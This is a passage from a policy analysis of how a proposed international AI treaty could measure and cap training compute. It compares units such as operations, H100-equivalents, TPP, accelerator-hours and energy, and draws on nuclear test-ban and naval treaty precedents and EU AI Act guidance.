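Article II limits a cluster outside monitored facilities to the speed of 16 H100s and to their combined memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so an A100, at 312 trillion, counts as 0.32 of an H100, and the speed limit alone would allow an owner 50 of them. But many A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory, as much as an H100, so 17 of those would exceed the memory limit with only a third of the permitted speed.

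The memory limit is meant to make secret training across many small clusters harder, but it also shows why a treaty should list the common chips by name and say how many of each an owner may keep. The list could also give each chip's peak rate in every number format and its typical power draw. Inspectors could then convert accelerator-hours or kilowatt-hours into operations without negotiating the figures during a dispute.

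#### A default utilisation

Articles II to IV don't specify what utilisation inspectors should assume when a developer can't or won't prove its own. If inspectors found 600,000 H100-hours that the owner couldn't explain, one side could assume full utilisation and call this a violation in good faith, while the other assumed 40% and denied it. A rule presuming full utilisation would settle the dispute, as long as inspectors also knew the number format.

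#### A rule for conflicting readings

Suppose a developer calculates 8 × 10^23 operations from its model and data, but its chips repeated every forward pass to save memory. The counters would show a third more, or 1.07 × 10^24, which is over the limit. Article II counts the operations "done", which seems to support using the counters' figure. But the draft doesn't discuss repeated operations and has no general rule for readings that disagree.

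The draft has a rule for number formats that applies the higher of two counts. The drafters could extend this rule to readings from different instruments. The developer would then have to plan its run so that every reasonable estimate stayed below 10^24, which would make the practical limit somewhat lower than the written one.

That seems too strict for a developer who has opened its code and data to inspectors. A better rule might accept the calculated total, including repeated operations, once inspectors have confirmed it, and use the highest hardware-based estimate when the developer refuses access.

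#### A body that can change the numbers

Article III creates a technical body whose director can change the training thresholds and the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could let a stricter limit lapse by vetoing it.

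The emergency power covers the thresholds but doesn't mention the definitions. If a new type of chip made the counting rules obsolete, the director would have to lower the thresholds while the definitions were revised through the ordinary process. The director would also need to consider the thresholds and the cluster size together. If the ban threshold fell to 10^23 operations and the cluster size stayed the same, 16 H100s could reach it in 73 days at full 16-bit speed.

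*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have governments review the threshold at a conference at least once a year, which may be too slow if algorithms keep improving threefold annually. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer very strong safety guarantees.

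*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel choose the new number by regularly running a broad set of tests on new models. When a model matched an earlier one's performance with fewer operations, the panel would adjust the threshold, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Both governments could then examine the panel's reason for each change.

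### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, as a precedent for a numerical cap. The treaty banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The treaty is also the closest precedent for a limit set in one unit and checked in another, because neither side could observe the energy of the other's explosions and each had to estimate it from the magnitude of the seismic waves.

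The conversion depended on geology. For the American test site in Nevada, seismologists fitted a formula of about:

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(yield in kilotons)

For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they later arrived at:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the seismic waves. A 150-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would have given an estimated yield of more than 450 kilotons.

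American analysts corrected for this effect but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations of the treaty. Many seismologists replied that the government's yield estimates were too high. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

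The negotiators had foreseen the problem. Under the 1974 protocol, each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that both could calibrate their seismic formulas. But the exchange was due only at ratification, and the United States held back from ratifying. By the 1980s it was holding back mainly because it didn't trust the verification, and that distrust helped keep secret the data that might have settled the argument.

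The two governments ended the deadlock with an experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. Both teams recorded seismic waves and lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the teams estimated the yield by using electrical pulses to measure how fast the cable shortened. Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests at its site.

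A new protocol followed in June 1990. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, using cables at the test site and seismic stations inside the other country. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

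The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit stayed at 150 kilotons while the governments argued for years about how to convert seismic readings into explosive yield. They made progress once each could measure an explosion on the other's territory. An AI treaty could start with a similar experiment, in which each side runs an agreed training job on the other's chips while both record the hours, the chip counter readings and the electricity used. A job of 10^22 operations would take 1,000 H100s about seven hours at 40% utilisation, so calibration would take little computing time. The two sides would be wise to do this before ratification, or at least not to make access to the data depend on ratification.

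The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. They could tolerate such breaches because both already had bombs far larger than 150 kilotons, so a test of 160 kilotons would have changed very little. Scher and colleagues, however, fear that a single training run could be catastrophic, so their limit could allow for measurement error only if it were set well below the level they consider dangerous.

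The analogy fails in two other ways. Seismic waves from a 150-kiloton explosion travel around the world, but a training run produces no comparable signal that a foreign government could record. The rock under Semipalatinsk also didn't change between tests, so a calibration stayed valid for years. An AI inspectorate would have to repeat its calibration for each new chip, and probably after major software changes.

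### The Washington Naval Treaty

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, whereas a count of operations depends on rules about what to include. A better comparison is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their warships. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty because its limits forced navies to scrap existing ships, and their own threshold is similarly below the compute used for some existing models.

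The naval treaty capped new battleships at 35,000 tons of "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The exclusion suited Britain and the United States, whose ships needed a lot of fuel to cross oceans. It also meant a ship at sea could weigh much more than its official figure. The British battleship *Nelson*, which entered service in 1927, weighed between 33,000 and 34,000 tons under the treaty's definition and about 38,000 with full tanks.

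Some of the uncounted weight was useful in battle. Several navies put tanks of fuel or water along the sides of their battleships, where the liquid helped absorb torpedo blasts. The tanks' steel walls counted towards the limit, but the fuel inside didn't.

A limit on operations can leave out useful work in the same way. Keep the Future Human has one of the broadest definitions of what to count, covering every computation that could have affected the finished model. If a large model produces the training data for a small one, the operations used to train the large model count towards the small model's total. But if a developer trains several models and people choose one to keep, the discarded ones don't count. A developer could train twenty models just under the limit, pick the best and declare only a twentieth of the work. The exclusion is understandable, since the discarded models contributed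 no numbers to the final one, but the developer still benefits from having had a choice.

The naval treaty also had no inspectors, so governments mostly relied on one another's declared figures. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and British engineers worked out that it was well over the 10,000 tons allowed for cruisers. Engineers can estimate a ship's weight, even years after its launch, from its dimensions and how deep it sits in the water. Inspectors can't work out from a finished model's parameters how many operations went into training it, so they have to collect evidence during training or rely on records that they can test. So an exclusion that was only inconvenient in a naval treaty could be much harder to police in an AI treaty.

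### Whether more units mean more disputes

Each additional unit gives governments something else to disagree about. They can pick whichever reading best supports accusing a rival or denying their own violation. Honest developers would also face more false alarms. Suppose inspectors use four independent checks, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a legal run. The chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

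Writing the treaty in a single unit wouldn't remove the need for conversions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set its limit only in kilotons, and the United States and the Soviet Union still spent years disputing how to estimate the yield of a test. Inspectors can't observe operations directly, just as seismologists couldn't observe kilotons directly. Even if the text doesn't mention accelerator-hours or electricity, governments will collect that evidence, and each will convert it to operations using its own assumptions.

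Drafters can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving the readings different legal effects. Exceeding the limit on operations or keeping an undeclared cluster would be a violation. An odd reading from a counter or an electricity meter would only allow inspectors to ask questions. If inspectors could do so only after two of the four checks raised an alarm, the chance of a false inquiry would fall from 19% to 1.4%.

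The lower figure has a drawback, because a cheat who could stop three of the checks from flagging a run would escape even if the fourth flagged it. It is also valid only if the checks fail independently. Estimates from hours and from electricity often use the same guess about utilisation, so if that guess is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction.

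## Whether each unit keeps its meaning as chips and number formats change

A treaty's conversion table would start to go out of date as soon as manufacturers released a new chip. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Old chips also stay in use for years, and the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), according to the think tank IFP, although the newer Blackwell chips already made up nearly twice as much installed capacity. The limit would therefore have to work for several generations of chips at once.

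### One run on three chips

Suppose a developer trains a model using 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. The table shows how other measurements of that run depend on the hardware and the number format. H100-equivalent hours are accelerator-hours multiplied by the chip's 16-bit speed relative to an H100.

| Chip and number format | Accelerator-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Energy used by the chips |
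|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 2.2 million | 702,000 | 890 MWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 702,000 | 702,000 | 490 MWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 351,000 | 351,000 | 250 MWh |
| B200, 16-bit | about 300,000 | 702,000 | about 300 MWh |
| B200, 8-bit | about 150,000 | 351,000 | about 150 MWh |
| B200, 4-bit | about 75,000 | 176,000 | about 75 MWh |

The energy column uses each chip's maximum power, which is 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 1,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024. The B200 rows are the roughest because they are based on Epoch AI's estimates that the chip does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100, that a modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed.

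The same training run takes about 30 times as many accelerator-hours in the first row as in the last, and 12 times as much energy. Better chips reduce the hours by a factor of about 7.5 and the energy by a factor of about three, and smaller number formats reduce both by a further factor of four. Converting to H100-equivalent hours removes the effect of the chip but not of the format.

These figures are idealised. A real run would probably keep some calculations in a larger format, so it would save less than the table shows. Utilisation would also differ between chips.

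It is unclear what counts as one accelerator. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, and a treaty that counted chips would count one of these the same as an A100. More ordinary chips also change quickly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped in the third quarter was therefore about 21% more powerful than the average one shipped in the second, and equal to about 2.5 H100s.

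Counter readings would also vary because chips differ in how much padding they add. Google's recent TPUs work best when the dimensions of a calculation are multiples of 256. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI in which one dimension of the attention calculation is only 64. For the same model and data, a counter that included the padding would show more operations on such a TPU than on a chip that works in smaller blocks, although the number of operations calculated from the model would be the same.

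### How much a fixed limit would loosen

If performance per chip kept growing 1.6-fold a year, a limit in accelerator-hours would permit about 110 times as many operations after ten years.

A limit in kilowatt-hours would loosen more slowly, though the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had doubled every two years. The 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but it says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example, a threefold gain between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, works out at 32% a year, so the slower figure is probably closer for NVIDIA's chips. After ten years, an energy limit would permit 13 times as many operations if efficiency grew 29% a year, and 29 times as many if it grew 40%.

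Both projections may be too high. Some of the past growth in speed came from smaller number formats, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats in use today.

Drafters could compensate by lowering the limit every year as the newest chips became more efficient. But a developer that still used A100s would then lose part of its allowance each year, although its own chips hadn't improved. Energy limits would also favour developers with more efficient chips from the start. In 2024, the H100 could perform up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion. At those rates, 10^24 operations would take 198 MWh on H100s and 132 MWh on Meta's chips.

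A limit in operations avoids all of this, though better algorithms would still weaken it.

### H100-equivalents and TPP

Limits on clusters need a way to add up different chips. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues uses the H100-equivalent, which it defines by either of two ratings. One is speed with 16-bit numbers, and the other is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

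MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied.

An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many steps, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which is 0.32 times the H100's.

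TPP gives a chip one rating however its owner uses it, which helps an inspector decide how many chips somebody may keep. Epoch AI uses a similar unit, bit-operations per second, to track how much computing power buyers get for their money.

The same property makes TPP a bad basis for limiting the size of a training run. If a treaty limited total bit-operations, a developer could double its operations by switching from 16 bits to 8, and again by switching to 4.

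The draft's two ratings agree for the H100 but could differ for a chip designed mainly for small formats. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers would count as about half an H100 by its 16-bit speed, but as two by its TPP in the 8-bit format. An owner could keep 31 of these chips outside monitored facilities under the first rating but only 7 under the second. The draft joins the ratings with "or" and doesn't specify which applies, but using whichever is higher would remove the ambiguity.

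The formula also excludes "sparse" speeds, which some chips reach by skipping part of the arithmetic. In one NVIDIA scheme, the developer sets half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and the chip skips the operations on them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on the non-zero parameters. An inspector estimating operations from hardware would need to know whether a developer had used this scheme, because it changes the relevant peak rate.

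Smaller number formats also weaken the link between the draft's cluster limit and its training limit. Sixteen H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation need five years to reach 10^24 operations, but they would need only about 15 months if they could train with 4-bit numbers. Six B200s would probably fit within the cluster limit, so a small unmonitored cluster could become a real problem if 4-bit training works well.

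### Whether a smaller operation should count for less

Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, developers would count both the actual number of operations, in whatever format they used, and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. They would then use the higher total.

The draft doesn't explain how to do the conversion. The simplest method would be to weight operations by bit length, so that a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones and an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. The table applies this method to four runs, each with 6 × 10^23 actual operations.

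| Format | 16-bit equivalent | Total that counts | Under the 10^24 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 16-bit | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |

A developer who uses small numbers gets no discount, while one who uses 32-bit numbers pays double.

Other conversions would give very different totals for the 32-bit run. An inspector could count the 16-bit operations the chip would have completed in the same time. On an H100, the general-purpose units that handle ordinary 32-bit arithmetic perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores, so each 32-bit operation could count as about sixteen 16-bit operations. Someone who cared only about the finished model might count it as little more than one. The choice of method hardly matters for modern training, because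 an 8-bit or 4-bit operation is unlikely to count as more than one 16-bit operation under any of these methods, so the actual number of operations applies.

An annex should still specify the conversion and how to count calculations that mix formats. Chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits. In such cases TPP uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, and the treaty could apply the same rule to operations.

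#### What the format does to the model

Counting operations in different number formats equally makes sense if the format has little effect on what a model learns from each operation. Erben and colleagues take roughly this view, writing that a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit format with the same number of operations. Developers therefore prefer the 16-bit format, which can halve the training time.

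By that standard, doubling the count for 32-bit operations is too harsh, though there is some reason for it, because it removes an incentive to use them. Developers now choose small formats to save money, but under a strict cap on operations, a rich developer might accept a slower and more expensive run to get slightly better results from each operation.

The comparison between 32 and 16 bits doesn't show whether 8-bit or 4-bit operations are just as useful. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising, citing DeepSeek's work. Scher and colleagues already assumed 8-bit numbers when they estimated the cost of training runs on B200s. Their assumption suggests that 8-bit training is practical, but it doesn't measure how much a model loses from the lower precision. The case for counting operations equally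 is weakest for 4-bit numbers, because their rounding is much coarser.

Even so, counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, is the safer rule for a ban. If a 4-bit operation contributes less to training than a 16-bit one, the total overstates the run's effective compute, but the developer can avoid this penalty by using a larger format. Discounting operations by bit length would be riskier, because if 8-bit operations turned out to be nearly as useful as 16-bit ones, developers could train with almost twice as much effective compute as the drafters intended.

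#### Changing format during a run

The number format does not affect 6ND, but it changes the peak rate used in any hardware-based estimate. Some developers may change format partway through training, and Erben and colleagues would apply the right peak rate to each phase.

Suppose a run takes 400,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, half with 16-bit numbers and half with 8-bit. It performs 8.5 × 10^23 operations, which is legal under the draft treaty. An inspector who assumed 16-bit throughout would calculate 5.7 × 10^23, while one who assumed 8-bit throughout would calculate 1.14 × 10^24 and might accuse the developer of a violation. The limit keeps its meaning in all three cases, but the inspector needs a reliable record of the formats to apply it.

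### BitNet and the coefficient of 0.16

BitNet is a language-model design that stores each parameter in a single bit. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, so the chip can add or subtract the incoming value instead of multiplying it.

Erben and colleagues suggest that this could cut the training formula from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They get about 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38.3, because BitNet's arithmetic used 38.3 times less energy than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic in figures for a model with 30 billion parameters.

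The result is the number of ordinary 16-bit operations that would have used the same energy, not a count of the operations performed. Even if BitNet removed every multiplication from the forward and backward passes, the additions would remain, and the formula would be 3ND, about nineteen times 0.16ND. The real saving could be smaller still, because the backward pass may need ordinary numbers. The footnote with the calculation also describes 0.16ND as an estimate of inference compute, although 6 is the coefficient for training and inference takes only 2 operations per parameter.

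Under a treaty limit of 10^24 operations, a model with 30 billion parameters could train on about 5.6 trillion tokens if operations are counted as 6ND, but about 210 trillion if they are counted as 0.16ND. BitNet models may not learn as much per token as ordinary ones, but the limit shouldn't depend on assuming that they learn 38 times less.

An energy-based coefficient would also change with the hardware. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings for BitNet that range from 8.8-fold to 38.8-fold. Those savings correspond to coefficients between 0.68 and 0.15, so the same run could count as several different sizes under the treaty. A treaty that limits operations would then share the main weakness of an energy limit.

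Their main text gives better advice, which is to count the operations actually performed without converting them into full-precision equivalents. The rule from Scher and colleagues would have a similar effect, because it keeps the total from falling below the number of operations performed.

The EU's AI Act measures training in "floating point operations", so a developer that trained with whole numbers could argue that it had performed hardly any. The draft treaty uses the same name but defines the measure by the number of "mathematical operations", which is broader. To close this loophole, a treaty should explicitly count every addition or multiplication, whatever type of number the chip uses.

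### When generating text is part of training

Operations per second can also be a misleading measure of what a chip can do, even in a fixed number format. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by how well they run finished models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It expresses the result in equivalents of NVIDIA's GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

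Memory matters because a language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory but performs only two operations with each one. A model with 30 billion parameters in 16-bit format takes up 60 gigabytes. An H100 at its peak rate could do the arithmetic for one token in 0.06 milliseconds, but its memory would have to be hundreds of times faster to deliver the parameters in that time, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

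Operators reduce the waste by generating text for many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Nexithon Technologies reports that in benchmarks, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system produced about 48,900 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, but about 800 when handling five. The hardware's peak rate can't explain this sixtyfold difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that AI agents also need a lot of memory for their long conversations, and that the chips must pass stored results to one another.

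Newer chips have improved at running AI agents faster than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By these estimates, the capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit computing capacity grew almost 1.8-fold.

This matters for a limit on training because reinforcement learning involves generating text. The model generates answers to many problems, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Generating each token takes 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. The share is larger if the developer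 discards some answers without training on them.

Generation can take up a much larger share of the time than of the operations. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 10^24 operations on H100s with 16-bit numbers, a quarter of them for generation, and that utilisation is 40% during the training steps but only 10% during generation. The training steps take 527,000 accelerator-hours and generation takes 702,000, for a total of 1.23 million. If the developer moves to a chip with the same peak rate but better memory, and this raises utilisation during generation to 20%, the total falls to 878,000 hours, although the number of operations and the chip's FLOP/s rating are the same.

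The utilisation figures are only illustrative, but they show why a conversion table based on peak rates could work well for pre-training and badly for reinforcement learning. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation throughout would overestimate the operations by 75% on the first chip and by 25% on the second. A treaty could reduce the error by having developers report generation hours separately and setting a different default utilisation for them.

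The total number of operations remains a consistent measure of the run's size, because waiting for memory adds no operations. The limit on unmonitored clusters is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for training but argue that operations per second matter more overall, which is reasonable for pre-training, where the chips process many tokens at once. But for reinforcement learning, two clusters rated at 16 H100-equivalents could finish the same run at quite different speeds. The draft's separate memory cap helps only a little, because it limits how much data the chips can hold, not how quickly they can read it.

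Replacing H100-equivalents with an inference index would require assuming particular models, text lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests, and revising the index as those changed. It would be simpler to keep the H100-equivalent as the legal rating and add a cap on total memory speed, which would restrict chips that are unusually good at generating text.

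## Where a declared total can fall short of the truth

Even when a unit keeps its meaning, a developer can report a total that is too low. It may give a false figure, by mistake or on purpose, or the rules may let it leave out some of the work. Inspectors can look for false figures, but a developer that leaves out only what the rules allow has done nothing wrong, so drafters have to decide in advance which omissions to allow.

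### Figures that rest on the declarant's word

Every unit depends on some figures that outsiders can't easily observe. The table lists the main ones, assuming nobody has tampered with the counters or meters. "In proportion" means understating the input by 10% lowers the total by 10%.

| Unit | What the declarant supplies | How far an error moves the total |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated operations | Tokens processed | In proportion |
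| | Active parameters | In proportion |
| | Length of the texts | Ignoring it misses about 7% of a run like Llama's, or 40% if every text had 131,000 tokens |
| Accelerator-hours | Which chips worked on the run, and for how long | In proportion |
| Hardware-based estimate | Accelerator-hours | In proportion |
| | Utilisation | Threefold between 20% and 60% |
| | Number format | Twofold between 16-bit and 8-bit, fourfold between 16-bit and 4-bit |
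| Chip counters | Number format | Same as for the hardware-based estimate |
| | Which model the work went into | In proportion |
| | Operations repeated to save memory, if the rules exclude them | Up to a quarter of the reading |
| Metered energy | Share of the reading that belongs to the run | In proportion |
| | Overheads, chip power and utilisation, when converting to operations | About fivefold in the earlier example |

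Utilisation is the most troublesome of these because a wide range of values is believable. A developer could declare a million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers as anything from 7.1 × 10^23 operations, which is within MIRI's limit, to 2.1 × 10^24, which is more than twice the limit.

Some mistakes come from figures that are correct by themselves. In the 6ND formula, D is the number of tokens processed, but a developer might use the size of its data set instead. If a model is trained on the same 600 billion tokens four times, D is 2.4 trillion, and using the size of the data set gives a quarter of the true total. Utilisation and peak rate also have to refer to the same number format. Combining an 8-bit utilisation figure with the 16-bit peak of an H100 would give half the true total.

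Small errors compound because the formulas multiply their inputs. A developer who understated the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation by 10% each would declare a total 27% too low. The true total would be 37% above the declared one, slightly outside the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

The European Commission accepts that 30% margin because developers may have to estimate their compute before training ends. Its first draft of the rules, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), had no overall margin and presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. If a treaty banned runs above 10^24 operations, a 30% margin would let a developer declare 10^24 for a run of 1.3 × 10^24. The treaty could instead require the declared total plus 30% to stay under the limit, which would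 cap declarations at about 7.7 × 10^23.

If a regulator averages the two estimates a developer has to report, the developer could lower the result by understating just one. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean in their annex but the geometric mean in their main text. If the developer halves one of two equal estimates, the geometric mean falls by 29% and the harmonic mean by 33%. Using the higher estimate would avoid this. It wouldn't help if the developer understated the token count, because that would usually lower the utilisation figure too, and therefore both estimates.

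### What the rules leave out

Rules about which work counts toward a total can change it more than any of these errors. The table compares the advice of Erben and colleagues, the final EU guidelines, and a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

| Does this work count? | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | No | No, if they helped only by teaching people something | No |
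| Generating synthetic data | No, if other models could reuse it | Yes, unless the data is public | No stated rule |
| Training a teacher model | No | No | No stated rule |
| Models combined into one | Depends on how the developer combines them | Yes, all of them | Yes, if the developer then trains them together |
| Recomputation to save memory | No explicit rule | No | No |

All three exclude discarded experiments. The Forum reasons that the final model contains no information from the discarded versions. But a developer could train a model halfway, continue it in three different ways and keep the best result. If the finished model took 10^24 operations from start to finish, the chips performed 2 × 10^24, and the developer could lawfully leave half of them unreported.

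The Commission also changed its position on experiments. Its draft excluded activities before the main pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs. The final guidelines exclude work based on its purpose, regardless of when it takes place.

The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation, which the Forum argues saves memory without making the model more capable.

#### Synthetic data

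Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it if developers could reuse the data for other models. They compare it to text written by people, which takes no compute to produce, and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model generated a given data set. They acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

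The European Commission counts the compute used to generate any data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

The discarded samples can account for most of the operations. If a model generates ten tokens for every one it later trains on, generation takes 20N operations per token kept and training takes 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. A total that left out generation would omit 77% of the operations.

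These figures are illustrative, but generating synthetic data can take a large share of compute in practice. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, reports that synthetic data generation made up about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's language model phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the data.

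A developer that uses another company's model may not know how much compute each answer took, and one that buys a finished data set may not know how many answers the seller discarded. The European Commission's draft would have accepted a reasonable, documented estimate in such cases.

The final guidelines exempt public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. On a literal reading, a developer could exclude the compute used to generate its own data from the total by publishing that data. A treaty could prevent this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate data, even if it later publishes the data.

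#### Teacher and reward models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" by imitating the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. This can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, an early language model called BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Erben and colleagues and the European Commission both exclude the teacher's own training from the total. The omission matters less under a ban than under the AI Act, because a teacher trained after the treaty took effect would also have to stay below the limit. The problem is older teachers such as Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and whose training compute was far above MIRI's limit. Drafters would have to decide whether special limits on the further training of older models also cover new models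 that learn from them.

Erben and colleagues would count the operations a teacher model performs to produce probabilities for a student model, but not those it performs to write reusable text. They reason that the probabilities are specific to the student's training, but that isn't always true. If the teacher no longer changes and the texts are fixed, its probabilities don't depend on the student, and a second student could use them too. It is hard to see why a treaty should treat the two outputs differently.

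The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would include it when the two models train together and each improves the other. If the reward model no longer changes, they would count only the compute used to run it.

#### Models built from other models

The rules for combining models can produce even larger differences. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^23 operations each and uses them as the experts in one mixture-of-experts model. Before any further training, the total would be 9 × 10^23 under Erben and colleagues' rule, which counts only the largest of the combined models, and 9 × 10^24 under the European Commission's, which counts all ten.

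Erben and colleagues argue that combining models in this way mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They accept that developers could use the rule to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens. They had seen no evidence of this becoming common in 2025, but a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to hide compute this way.

They recommend a different rule when developers average the parameters of several models. Work the models share counts once, and the separate work on each is added. If four models start from a common base that took 6 × 10^23 operations, and each receives 10^23 more, their average counts as 10^24. The same four models used as experts would count as only 7 × 10^23.

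#### Small items and variants

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that this is small compared with thresholds set a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a ban has a single cut-off. A run of just under 1.25 × 10^24 operations could appear to comply with a limit of 10^24. DeepSeek's post-training for R1 took roughly 20% of the budget, so the training that taught a model to reason could nearly qualify as minor.

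The Frontier Model Forum sets a stricter tolerance of 5% for approximations, but it would only require developers to report the best variant of each base model every six months. Under a ban, inspectors would need to know about every variant that exceeded the limit.

Developers might also ask to exclude safety training from the declared total. Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and their effects on safety and capability are hard to separate.

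#### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 operations to train a model, 3 × 10^23 to generate private synthetic data for it with an older model, and 4 × 10^23 on failed experiments. Training the older model took 5 × 10^24.

| Rule | Declared total |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 8 × 10^23 |
| European Commission | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Keep the Future Human, which adds the older model's training | 6.1 × 10^24 |
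| Everything, including the failed experiments | 6.5 × 10^24 |

A developer could report any of these totals honestly, depending on the rule, and only the first would be under MIRI's limit.

### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B

For some systems, producing the training data takes almost all the compute. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran a search that produced a better choice than the network's first guess, and the network then trained on the result. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it about 10^11, a ratio of about 540 to 1.

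If a future system had the same ratio and performed 10^24 operations in total, a developer who counted only the training would declare 1.8 × 10^21. That is less than a fifth of the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's treaty would start to require approval.

Erben and colleagues would count the search. They propose asking two questions about any computation, and including it if the answer to either is yes:

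- Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
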